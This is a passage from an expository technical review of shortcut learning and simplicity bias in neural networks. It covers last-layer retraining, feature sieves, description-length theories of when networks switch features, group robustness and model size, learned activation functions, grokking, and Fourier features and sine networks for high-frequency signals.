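If a network has learned the robust feature but gives it too little weight, retraining its last layer should be enough to recover the feature. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from every group. The shortcut doesn't predict the label in this set, so using it doesn't help the new layer fit the data. The method matched or outperformed the best alternatives on standard benchmarks. On large ImageNet networks, it reduced reliance on backgrounds and texture after minutes of retraining on one graphics processor.

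Retraining the last layer fails when the network has not learned the necessary distinctions. Du tested it on a network that had used digits to narrow the choice between four photo classes, which made finer distinctions between the photos unnecessary. Retraining on images without the misleading link between digit and class recovered only part of those distinctions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photos alone. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment suggests that very long training can weaken the unused feature further.

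Deep feature reweighting also needs group labels for the held-out images, so someone must already know the shortcut. LaBonte and colleagues seemed to remove this requirement in 2023. They found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out images came from the training set and had the same shortage of rare groups.

Hill and colleagues first hypothesized that retraining helps because networks compress the features of each class almost to a single point on training images but not on held-out ones, which would give the new layer better data to learn from. They found no sign of this compression during training of ordinary length on four benchmarks. Instead, retraining helped a lot when the held-out set had a better balance of groups than the training set, and not at all when the balance was the same.

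Methods that seem to work without group labels improve the balance between groups indirectly. One gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 has about 25 times the weight of an example with p = 0.9. Images from rare groups usually have a low p, so they get more weight. Another uses equal numbers of examples from each class. In CelebA, this raises the share of blond people, and with it the share of blond men.

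### Making networks learn something else

If the network hasn't learned the losing feature, it has to be trained differently to recover it. In 2022, Damien Teney and others proposed training several models with a constraint that keeps them diverse. Different random starting weights aren't enough, since Shah and colleagues found that networks trained this way all learn the same simple feature.

One such constraint uses the input gradient, which measures how much a model's output changes with each input. For a linear classifier, the input gradient is the list of its weights. If one model relies entirely on colour, a penalty on similar input gradients pushes a second model to fit the labels through shape or some other property. Training then produces several candidate models, and someone still has to choose among or combine them.

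*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which Teney co-wrote, applies the idea after training. The method copies the parameters of a network's normalization layers several times and leaves all other weights fixed. As unlabelled test images arrive from the new source, it adjusts each copy to make its predictions more confident, while a penalty keeps the copies different. It then combines the copies' predictions. On images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, it improved on earlier methods of this kind by 1% to 4%, and penalizing similar input gradients stabilized it most.

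The feature sieve instead removes simple features from a single network. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) attach a small auxiliary network to one of the main network's early or middle layers and train it to predict the label from that layer's activations. This training doesn't change the main network, so the auxiliary network can find only features that are already in that layer.

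After a fixed number of batches, they freeze the auxiliary network and change the layers below it until it predicts each of the n classes with probability 1/n. This erases the features that the auxiliary network had found. Training alternates between finding and erasing features, while the later layers learn to predict the label from what remains. Attaching the auxiliary network to a later layer or giving it more layers allows the method to erase more complex features.

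On images that joined a digit to a photo, the sieve suppressed the digit and made the photo easier to decode from the later layers. Tiwari and Shenoy also report that it beat competing methods by 3.2% on photos of human activities against unusual backgrounds, 4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, and about 11% on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that ImageNet networks had misclassified. These are relative gains, so a rise in accuracy from 30% to 33.3% would count as 11%.

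The sieve doesn't need labels for the shortcut during training, but someone must choose several of its settings using validation data. On CelebA, Tiwari and Shenoy chose them by average accuracy across groups, which requires group labels. For the human activities, they tried validation images from the test set and, as a harder and more realistic case, images from the training set. For ImageNet-A, the validation images contained no examples that contradicted the shortcut, so the gain there is the best evidence that the sieve can help without examples of the new conditions.

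### Telling a shortcut from a good simple feature

A common objection to all these methods is that no algorithm can tell a shortcut from a good simple feature by looking at the training data. Both predict the label, and they differ only under conditions that the data don't include. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment from earlier work, in which a network learns from a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. The network can learn to play chess or to follow arrows, and both fit the book perfectly. If future games also come with arrows, following them is the better rule.

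They reply that the network should learn both. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, and the book contains enough information to learn chess as well. This approach doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, but it doesn't settle what the network should do when the two features disagree. On Colored MNIST, the size of the penalty decided whether the network could follow shape when colour conflicted with it, and the researchers set the penalty using images in which colour was misleading. They also accept that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features protects a network from overfitting when the strong feature still predicts the label on new data.

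Puli and colleagues avoid part of the problem by considering only tasks where the robust feature completely determines the label and the shortcut sometimes fails, such as recognizing a bird or a hair colour. In these tasks, a model that relies on the robust feature will have the highest accuracy even on ordinary validation data, so nobody needs to label the groups. The results in the "unknown" columns support this, although spectral decoupling still lost 11 points on CelebA without group labels. The assumption doesn't hold for every task. In medical prediction, for example, there may be no single feature of a patient that determines the outcome.

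The argument also fails if the shortcut agrees with the label in every training example. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, a classifier could then give every example the same margin by using the robust input, the shortcut, or any mixture of the two. Of these solutions, the one with the smallest weights relies almost entirely on the shortcut, because the shortcut is ten times as large as the robust input.

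Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the simple feature may be the best one, so they include ordinary training, without any erasing, among the options they compare on validation data. If those data come from the same source as the training data, the comparison will favour erasing a shortcut only when this also improves accuracy on that source. Shifted validation data can show directly whether erasing the feature helps, but then the outside information comes from whoever collected the data.

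Unlabelled data from the new conditions provide less help. Shamsi and colleagues ran an existing adaptation method five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The five resulting networks were almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most confident network was the second least accurate, at 34.6%, so choosing by confidence would not have found the best one.

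## How much data does it take to move a network off a shortcut?

The amount depends on how much harder the robust rule is to learn than the shortcut, and on how often the shortcut gives the wrong label. Marty and colleagues combine the two in a simple formula. On a set of coloured digits, it accurately predicted how many examples a small network needs before it switches from one feature to another. The formula also implies that more data won't help if the shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the robust rule does, and that a very large data set can make a network less robust. Experiments on rare groups suggest that the mix of examples often matters more than their number.

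### Counting bits

Suppose we want to send the labels of N training examples to someone who already has the inputs. We can send a model first, and then whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the correction takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed for the model and the corrections. Marty and colleagues propose that neural networks behave roughly as if they followed this principle.

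When labels are partly random, every model pays for the randomness equally, so we can leave that cost out. Let L be the length of a model in bits and D the excess bits it needs per label. The learner then picks the model with the smallest value of

L + N·D.

The first term plays the same role as the prior over functions. Suppose a shortcut has length L_s and excess D_s, while a robust rule is longer but more accurate, with length L_r and excess D_r. Their totals are equal when L_s + N·D_s = L_r + N·D_r, which gives

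N = (L_r − L_s)/(D_s − D_r).

Below this number of examples the shortcut has the smaller total, and above it the robust rule does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and requires 0.2 excess bits per label, while the robust rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and requires 0.02. A third rule also uses clues about the environment, meaning the source an example came from. In the X-ray case, it would combine signs in the lungs with the metal token that identifies the hospital. This rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and requires no excess bits per label.

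| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Rule using environment clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **300** | 1,020 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | **1,100** | **1,100** | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10,100 | **2,000** | 10,000 |
| 450,000 | 90,100 | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 21,000 | **10,000** |

The robust rule has the smallest total between 900/0.18 = 5,000 examples and 9,000/0.02 = 450,000 examples. More data helps at first, because encoding the shortcut's mistakes eventually takes more bits than stating a better rule. Past 450,000 examples, more data does harm, because the small saving per example from recognizing the hospital adds up to more than the 9,000 extra bits needed to state the third rule. That rule predicts best in the hospitals that supplied the training data but can fail in a new one. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related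 trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on data from the same source.

There isn't always a range of dataset sizes where the robust rule has the smallest total. If the third rule took only 1,050 bits, the learner would go straight from the shortcut to that rule at 4,750 examples. If the shortcut agreed with the label in every training example, D_s would be zero and the learner would never switch, however much data it had. With two equally common classes and fewer than 125 examples, spelling out every label at 1 bit each would take fewer bits than encoding the labels with the shortcut. Marty and colleagues accordingly describe memorization as the rational solution when data are very scarce.

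### Measuring the length of a model

To use the formula on real networks, we need the length of a model in bits. Counting the bits needed to list the weights would give a huge number that is a poor measure of how complicated the network's rule is. Marty and colleagues instead estimate the length from a learning curve, using a method called prequential (predictive sequential) coding. Blier and Ollivier (2018) had already applied this method to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*.

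The sender and receiver start with the same inputs, untrained network and training procedure. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction. Both then train the network on that label, the sender encodes the second label using the new prediction, and so on. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the same final network without receiving its weights. Retraining after every label would take too long, so researchers retrain only at certain dataset sizes and encode a block of labels in between. Blier and Ollivier encoded the MNIST labels this way in 4,100 bits, about 2% of what uniform guessing would need, with a network that reached 99.5% test accuracy.

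The total covers both the labels and the model. To isolate the model's share, Marty and colleagues subtract the number of bits the labels would have taken if the sender had used the final network from the start. Suppose encoding each new label with the network's predictions takes 1 bit for the first 500 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 1,000, and 0.02 bits after that. The early labels take 500 × 0.98 + 1,000 × 0.48 = 970 more bits than they would have with the final network, so the model's estimated length is 970 bits. On a graph, this is the area between the learning curve and the level where it flattens out.

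By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. Marty and colleagues measure each curve on data in which they have shuffled every feature except one, then use the formula to predict what a network does when all the features are available together. The separate curves don't show this, so the theory is more than the seemingly circular claim that networks use what they learn quickly.

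The subtraction is less well justified, because every bit in a prequential code encodes a label and none is set aside for the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same estimate and calls it useful but not rigorous. Yang, Shi and colleagues give a partial justification in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026). They show that for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the difference is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. They also report that its correlation with the generalization gap is above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

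This result gives an upper limit on a model's length, but the switching formula uses the difference between two lengths. Two upper limits can differ by much more or less than the lengths themselves do. The proof also probably doesn't cover the experiment below in which 15% of the labels are wrong, because those networks were trained with early stopping and didn't fit every label.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

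Marty and colleagues tested the formula on a variant of Colored MNIST in which each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, digits 0–4 are green and 5–9 are red. In the second, the colours are reversed. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units.

In one experiment, 75% of the images came from the first environment, and the digit's shape always gave the right label. Colour alone was right 75% of the time, so a network using it needed about 0.81 bits to encode each label, while one using shape needed none once it had learned the shapes. The formula predicted that networks would rely on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many.

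In another experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a network that used shape to 85% accuracy. The column of 32 pixels at the right edge of each image now held a black-and-white watermark. Each environment had its own set of 50 random watermark patterns. A network that had memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then infer the label from the colour. The formula predicted that networks would rely on shape at intermediate training set sizes and on the watermark at large ones.

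The researchers trained new networks on data sets of many sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Both predictions held. In the second experiment, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate data set size and then declined as the networks began to use the watermarks.

Across all the settings, which varied in how reliable the features were and how many watermark patterns the network had to memorize, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Encoding each label takes 0.72 bits using a colour that agrees with the label 80% of the time, and 0.14 bits using one that agrees 98% of the time. By the formula, a network would therefore need about five times as many images to abandon the more reliable colour for a shape that is always right.

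Marty and colleagues contradict themselves on how complexity affects the switch to watermarks. They write in the text that more watermark patterns delay it, but in a figure caption that more patterns bring it forward. The formula supports a delay, because a longer model raises the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged.

The theory also predicts an abrupt switch between features, because each candidate model in the calculation uses a separate set of features and the best compressor drops one feature entirely when it starts using the next. The trained networks switched gradually and used both features for a while. This makes sense, since a network that has only partly learned the shape of digits can still predict better by also using colour. In photographs, where many features each predict part of the label, there may be no single switching point to predict. The experiments also covered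 only one small architecture, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

### A less reliable feature that keeps winning

The networks of Shah and colleagues relied on a linear feature that was 95% accurate, even though each of the 49 slab features predicted every label. The formula allows this apparent counterexample if the slab rule is long enough. The linear feature carried no information in 10% of the examples, and each of those labels takes 1 bit to encode. That adds an average of 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 training examples. If networks behave like compressors, the slab rule must therefore be at least 4,000 bits longer for them than the linear rule.

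By program length, this is implausible, because each rule needs one direction in a 50-dimensional space and the slab rule adds only a few more cuts along it. But the relevant length here comes from the learning curve, and a network may need thousands of examples to find a slab. Without the linear feature, the networks learned the slabs from 40,000 examples, so if their predictions along the way were no worse than guessing, the slab rule's length is at most roughly 40,000 bits. Dividing by 0.1 gives 400,000 examples. The theory predicts that these networks would switch to the slabs somewhere between 40,000 and 400,000 examples.

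This prediction seems untested. Shah and colleagues used a single sample size in this experiment, and Marty and colleagues varied the sample size only for coloured digits.

The switch might not happen, because the formula compares finished rules, whereas gradient descent has to build a rule step by step. Gradient starvation can stop gradient descent from learning the slabs if it can also memorize the noisy examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a related case, in which the label is the parity of two bits and a linear feature is correlated with the label. In a two-layer ReLU network, the linear feature competes with the parity feature during training and eventually suppresses it.

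But memorization gets harder as the data set grows. With 400,000 examples, about 40,000 would be noisy, far too many for a network with a few hundred hidden units to memorize. The network would have to learn the slabs or misclassify many training examples. The compression account predicts that it would learn the slabs, while an account based on training dynamics allows either outcome. Training the same networks on larger samples would test that prediction.

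### Rare groups and the size of the network

In real data sets, the examples that contradict a shortcut often belong to a rare group, such as blond men in CelebA. A standard remedy is to give rare groups more weight in the loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that this remedy works for small networks and fails for large ones. They trained ResNet-10s of increasing width on CelebA, weighting the loss so that every group counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group. Worst-group error rose above 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training images, even though their average error fell.

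Sagawa and colleagues propose that networks large enough to memorize the exceptions favour the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorize. Their synthetic data had 3,000 examples, and a nearly noiseless shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of them. The core feature was so noisy that even the best rule based on it was wrong about 16% of the time. A network that uses the shortcut has to memorize about 300 examples, compared with about 480 for one that uses the core feature. Large models used the shortcut, and their error on the worst group levelled off at around 55%, while the best small model reached 28.5%.

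When the researchers made the groups equal in size, a network using the shortcut would have had to memorize 1,500 examples. Large models then did better on the worst group than small ones.

Both counts grow in proportion to the size of the data set, so ten times as much data with the same mix would still favour the shortcut. The compression account leads to the same conclusion, since here the shortcut is a better predictor than the core feature. More data moves a network off a shortcut only if the shortcut is the worse predictor, and otherwise the mix has to change.

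Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by removing examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest one, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weighted examples. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Weighting doesn't have this effect on large models because it doesn't change the largest-margin solution, while removing examples does.

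More recent work supports the memorization account. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks often classified rare groups perfectly in training but did consistently badly on them in validation and test data.

Larger networks aren't always worse for rare groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language networks of many sizes without weighting the groups, and found that size never hurt the worst group. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Sagawa and colleagues also found that networks of every size did badly on the worst group without group weighting. Size helped when the networks had been pretrained on other data. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18, while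 networks trained from scratch did not improve with size.

Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining might help because a pretrained network already contains part of the robust rule and needs fewer bits to encode the rest. If pretraining cut the bits needed for the robust rule in the illustration from 1,000 to 280, the network would switch at 1,000 examples instead of 5,000.

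LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and found that larger networks improved worst-group accuracy only when the classes were balanced with a suitable method. The improvement was up to 12 percentage points when the networks fit all the training data and up to 40 when they didn't. With no balancing or the wrong method, increasing network size made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it.

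The suitable method depends on which class contains the rare group. Showing the smaller class more often eventually ruined worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, probably because the network memorized the few rare examples it saw repeatedly. Removing examples from the larger class worked well on CelebA, where the rare group is in the smaller class, but did harm on Waterbirds, where it also removed examples of a rare group in the larger class, landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues got the best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by removing only part of the larger class and then showing the smaller one more often. Hill and colleagues found that balancing the groups instead of the classes also avoids the problem on Waterbirds, but this requires group labels.

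### Size in language models

Early work on language models found that larger models could rely more on shortcuts. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task about bets in which the examples in the prompt were all correct but contained an accidental pattern, because every bet with a positive expected value had won and every bet with a negative one had lost. Small models answered new questions almost at random, while larger ones picked up the pattern and were consistently wrong. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) also found larger models more prone to shortcuts, both with and without examples in the prompt.

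Later results are more mixed, but none suggests that size alone solves the problem. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models, which score other models' answers, on questions about images. Models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters became more accurate with size, but all did badly on the hardest shifts in the data. Giving less weight to training examples that a model could judge from the text or the image alone raised their average accuracy on shifted data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively. The largest model gained most, which fits the finding by LaBonte and colleagues that size helps when researchers also rebalance the data.

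*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three versions of the language model Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, that were fine-tuned on the same data. The data contained accidental patterns, such as shorter replies in Malay and Indonesian. All three models learned these patterns. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. The comparison covers only a few patterns, but the result is what one would expect if they helped to predict the training replies at every model size.

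## On which tasks is a simple function the wrong guess?

A preference for simple functions helps when the target is simple by the same measure, and reduces accuracy when it isn't. The target is simple in this sense in standard image classification, but not in many tables of mixed data, modular arithmetic, or signals with fine detail. Networks often do better on these last three kinds of task when researchers redesign them to favour more complex functions. But a network with no preference overfits, and in some problems smoothness is the only thing that distinguishes the right answer from the others.

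### Why simplicity is a good guess on average

The no-free-lunch theorems state that no learner is best on every problem. One of them, by David Wolpert, shows that with two classes, every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over every possible labelling of the data, because the training labels then carry no information about the unseen ones. A preference for simple functions can therefore help only if the labels people care about are unlike most possible labels.

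Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real labels are unusual because they are highly compressible. At most a share of 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings can be shortened by k bits or more, so almost no random string compresses noticeably. We can measure how far real labels compress by adding the bits needed to state a trained classifier to the bits needed to correct its predictions, as in the description-length calculation. Suppose a data set has 100,000 labels from two classes, the classifier takes 20,000 bits, and each label needs another 0.3 bits. The labels then take about 50,000 bits instead of 100,000, and the chance that random labels would compress that far is at most about 1 in 2^50,000.

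Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of a group of tabular data sets in this way. They also proved that on random labels, no classifier does noticeably better than guessing unless its description is about as long as the list of labels. A network that fits random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images must therefore store about 166,000 bits in its weights, or 3.3 bits per image.

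The same preference for simplicity can work on very different kinds of data. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed for photographs, but neighbouring pixels in the new images had no special connection. Even so, error bounds based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy.

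This argument makes simplicity a good guess on average, but it doesn't show that every target is simple. It also measures simplicity by program length. A target such as parity has a short program but changes abruptly, so a ReLU network will tend to guess it wrong.

### Learning the activation function

Teney and colleagues looked for real tasks on which the usual simplicity bias does harm. Because the activation function strongly affects how complex a network's functions are, they used an algorithm to find a suitable activation function for each of more than 20 data sets. They then checked whether the resulting networks were more accurate and more complex than ReLU networks.

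The learned activation function joins about 50 points between −5 and 5 with straight segments, and the points have adjustable heights, so it can take almost any shape. An inner loop trains a network with the function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the heights to lower the trained network's loss on held-out examples. Each outer step uses new random weights and a new split of the data, so the function can't adapt to one particular network. The researchers then trained new networks in the ordinary way with the finished function, and measured complexity by total variation. All the networks were small and fully connected, so the results don't show how much modern, larger architectures would gain.

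On four image classification datasets, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. When the outer loop started from a ReLU, it produced a smooth curve very similar to the widely used GELU. When it started from zero, it produced wave-like functions that performed about as well. Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers have settled by trial and error on activation functions that are close to the best for such tasks.

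The result changed when the same images were used for regression. Each network predicted the class number with a single output, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. The researchers measured accuracy by rounding the output to the nearest class. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks with four hidden layers. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photos of house numbers.

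| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same data set | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Learned on all four data sets | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

More complex networks were more accurate in regression but not in classification. This is probably because the regression targets were class numbers, which are arbitrary. Handwritten fours and nines look alike, but a regression network's output must move from 4 to 9 between them, passing through the values of four other digits. A classifier has a separate output for each class, and each output only has to rise for its own class.

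Teney and colleagues report positive transfer between these data sets, but the evidence for it is thin. An activation function learned on one set beat ReLU on another in only 4 of 12 combinations, and three of those were on CIFAR-10, where ReLU did little better than guessing.

Another comparison suggests that much of the gain came from fitting the training data more easily. On Fashion-MNIST, a network with one hidden layer reached 53.1% with ReLU, 57.2% with an activation function chosen for low loss on held-out data, and 56.7% with one chosen only for low loss on the training data. The ReLU network's main problem was therefore probably that it couldn't fit the target well, not that it fit the training data with the wrong function.

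The activation function also affects accuracy in ways that complexity doesn't capture. On SVHN, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy even when their total variation was the same. Two networks can have the same total variation even if their outputs oscillate in different places or directions.

### Tables and shortcuts

In tabular data, each column has its own meaning, and a small change in one column can change the answer sharply. For example, a shop's sales might fall to zero every Sunday, although Sunday is only one step from Saturday in the data. Decision trees handle these jumps easily because they split the data at thresholds in single columns, and they often outperform neural networks on tabular data.

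Teney and colleagues compared neural networks with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on 16 real tabular data sets. Plain ReLU networks generally did worse than the trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap, as did the much simpler tanh(αx), with α chosen on validation data. The best networks applied a separate learned function to each column before the first layer, and they sometimes beat the trees. These networks had sharp boundaries lined up with the columns, much like those of trees.

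Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some tables, where ReLU networks did nearly as well as any, and at high complexity on others, where the learned activation functions helped more. Randomly changing the weights of the best networks made their functions even more complex, so complex functions fill more of the space of possible weights in these designs. With ReLU, simple functions usually fill more of it.

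The same method can change which feature a network uses. On images that join a digit and a photo, like those of Shah and colleagues, a ReLU network again relied entirely on the digit. Teney and colleagues then learned one activation function to make the network use the digit and another to make it use the photo, and each moved the network towards the intended feature. Shah and colleagues had found no effect when they switched among four standard activation functions, so a function may need to be fitted to the task to make a difference.

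This still requires outside information, because the outer loop used validation images in which only the intended half predicted the label. Networks with the function that favoured photos did worse on photos than a network trained on unambiguous ones, and with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits.

### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described networks that fit their training data perfectly but failed on new examples, then began to generalize after much more training. They called this grokking. It typically appears on small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number.

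Teney and colleagues used this task and 21 similar ones. For addition, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 26, each encoded as a list of 26 zeros and a single 1, and must choose among 27 possible answers. They trained on 80% of the 729 possible pairs. ReLU networks either never generalized or did so after a long delay. Networks with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner, with almost no delay after fitting the training data.

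The activation functions learned for addition looked like sine waves, which makes sense because a sine wave repeats. If a unit gives the number a the weight 2πa/27 and the number b the weight 2πb/27, it outputs sin(2π(a + b)/27). This output depends only on the remainder when a + b is divided by 27, so it is the same for 20 + 10 as for 3 + 0. ReLU units don't repeat, so a network has to combine many of them to build this periodic pattern.

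The disappearance of grokking shows that the long delay depends on whether the architecture suits the target, as Teney and colleagues had predicted. Neither gradient descent nor the task makes the delay inevitable. Teney and colleagues cite related explanations from other researchers, one attributing the delay to the slow learning of high frequencies and another linking it to a poor match between the target and the network's initial features.

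One reason for caution is that the outer loop chose the activation function using held-out pairs from the same task, so it could build part of the rule into the function. An activation function learned on all 22 tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU, so the benefit isn't specific to one rule. But that function was tested on the same tasks it had been learned on. A second reason is that some networks with learned functions lost test accuracy when training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked kept theirs.

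### Fine detail in images and scenes

A coordinate network represents a single picture, three-dimensional shape or scene as a function. For a picture, it takes a pixel's position and outputs the colour there, so training it on every pixel stores the picture in its weights. Edges and textures are high-frequency functions of position, and a plain ReLU network trained on positions produces a blurred picture.

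Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, fix this by turning each position v into a list of waves before it enters the network. For each of several frequencies b_j, the list contains a_j·cos(2πb_j·v) and a_j·sin(2πb_j·v), where a_j sets the wave's strength. Multiplying the lists for two positions entry by entry and adding up the products gives

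γ(v₁)·γ(v₂) = Σ_j a_j² cos(2πb_j(v₁ − v₂)),

where γ(v) is the list for position v. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network depends on its inputs only through this sum, since all the lists have the same length. The kernel therefore depends only on the distance between positions, so its eigenvectors are waves, as they are for inputs on a circle.

If the network only took a weighted sum of the waves in the list, the eigenvalue for frequency b_j would be proportional to the square of that wave's strength, a_j². With a_j = 1/j² and b_j = j, a wave of frequency 10 would have 1/10,000 of the eigenvalue of a wave of frequency 1, so it would take 10,000 times as long to learn. With a_j = 1/j it would take 100 times as long, and with equal strengths it would take the same time. Later layers mix the frequencies, so the real eigenvalues differ, but strengthening the high-frequency waves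 still raises the eigenvalues at high frequencies.

Sine activations have a similar effect. If a unit in the first layer computes sin(2πb_j·v + φ_j) with a random shift φ_j, the product of its outputs at two positions is, on average over the shifts, ½·cos(2πb_j(v₁ − v₂)). The sum over units therefore has the same form, with the units' weights replacing the chosen frequencies. A sine unit with small weights oscillates slowly, which also explains how the sine networks of Hong and colleagues could still learn low frequencies first.

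### Why some bias has to remain

A network that learned all frequencies equally fast would no longer be slow to fit high ones, but it would be worse at predicting points it hasn't seen. At 32 evenly spaced points, a wave of frequency 33 has exactly the same values as a wave of frequency 1. Such a network fits the points with a mixture of the two waves, so if the target is the frequency-1 wave, its predictions are wrong almost everywhere between the points.

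Tancik and colleagues showed this with a signal sampled at 32 points, using ReLU networks with four layers of 1,024 units and strengths a_j = 1/j^p. As p fell, giving fast waves more strength, training loss kept falling, but loss on points between the samples was lowest at p = 1 and rose for smaller p. Networks with little strength at high frequencies (large p) essentially never learned the signal's fast parts.

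For pictures and scenes, the waves all had equal strength and randomly drawn frequencies. The spread of these frequencies mattered much more than the shape of their distribution. Too small a spread blurs the picture, and too large a spread adds false detail between the training points. Fourier features therefore replace a fixed guess about the target's frequencies with an adjustable one, which someone has to tune for each kind of signal.

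### Sine networks

*Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (Sitzmann et al., 2020) introduces SIREN, a network with sine units in every layer. When fitted to a natural image, SIREN and a ReLU network with Fourier-type inputs both reproduced the picture accurately, but only SIREN also reproduced its derivatives, which describe how the brightness changes from place to place. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so the derivative of a SIREN is another SIREN. The derivative of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so its second derivative is zero there.

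This matters when the training data describe slopes. For example, a shape can be stored as a function that gives each point's distance from the surface. At the surface, this function rises fastest in the direction the surface faces. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), SIRENs fitted to surface points and directions recovered much finer detail than ReLU networks, and one five-layer network could represent a whole room.

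Sine units need carefully chosen initial weights. *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), a review of coordinate networks, gives the rule that weights start uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. These weights have variance 2/n and a sine unit's output has variance of about ½, so the sum of n weight-input products has variance of about 1 in every layer. Without this balance, signals grow or shrink as they pass through the network. The review therefore describes SIREN as a joint design of activation function and initialization.

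### Differential equations

Scientists also train networks to solve differential equations. Recent work shows that a change that removes spectral bias in one problem may not remove it in another. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* studies networks with one input in which training adjusts only the output weights. It multiplies each ReLU unit by a triangular bump, so that the unit affects the output only within a small window. For ordinary regression, this cut the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from about 190,000 to 4.5 in networks of the same size. The improvement persisted when training also adjusted the hidden units.

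The same design failed on the Poisson equation, which describes phenomena such as the steady temperature in a heated rod. The usual loss measures errors in the slope of the solution. The slope of a wave of frequency k is proportional to k, so an error at that frequency counts k² times as much as in regression. If the regression eigenvalues are nearly equal, the new ones grow roughly as k². The network then learns high frequencies first, and the gap between the fastest and slowest rates grows with the square of the number of units. Removing this gap required an optimizer that rescales each step to cancel it. A design that suits one loss function can therefore need a different optimizer for another.

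A deep operator network (DeepONet) learns to solve an equation for many starting conditions at once. One part supplies a set of patterns in space, and the other, the branch network, takes a starting condition and outputs how much of each pattern the solution contains. Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, found that once there are enough patterns, most of the error comes from the branch network. To measure the error on each pattern, they replaced the learned patterns with the principal patterns of the training solutions.

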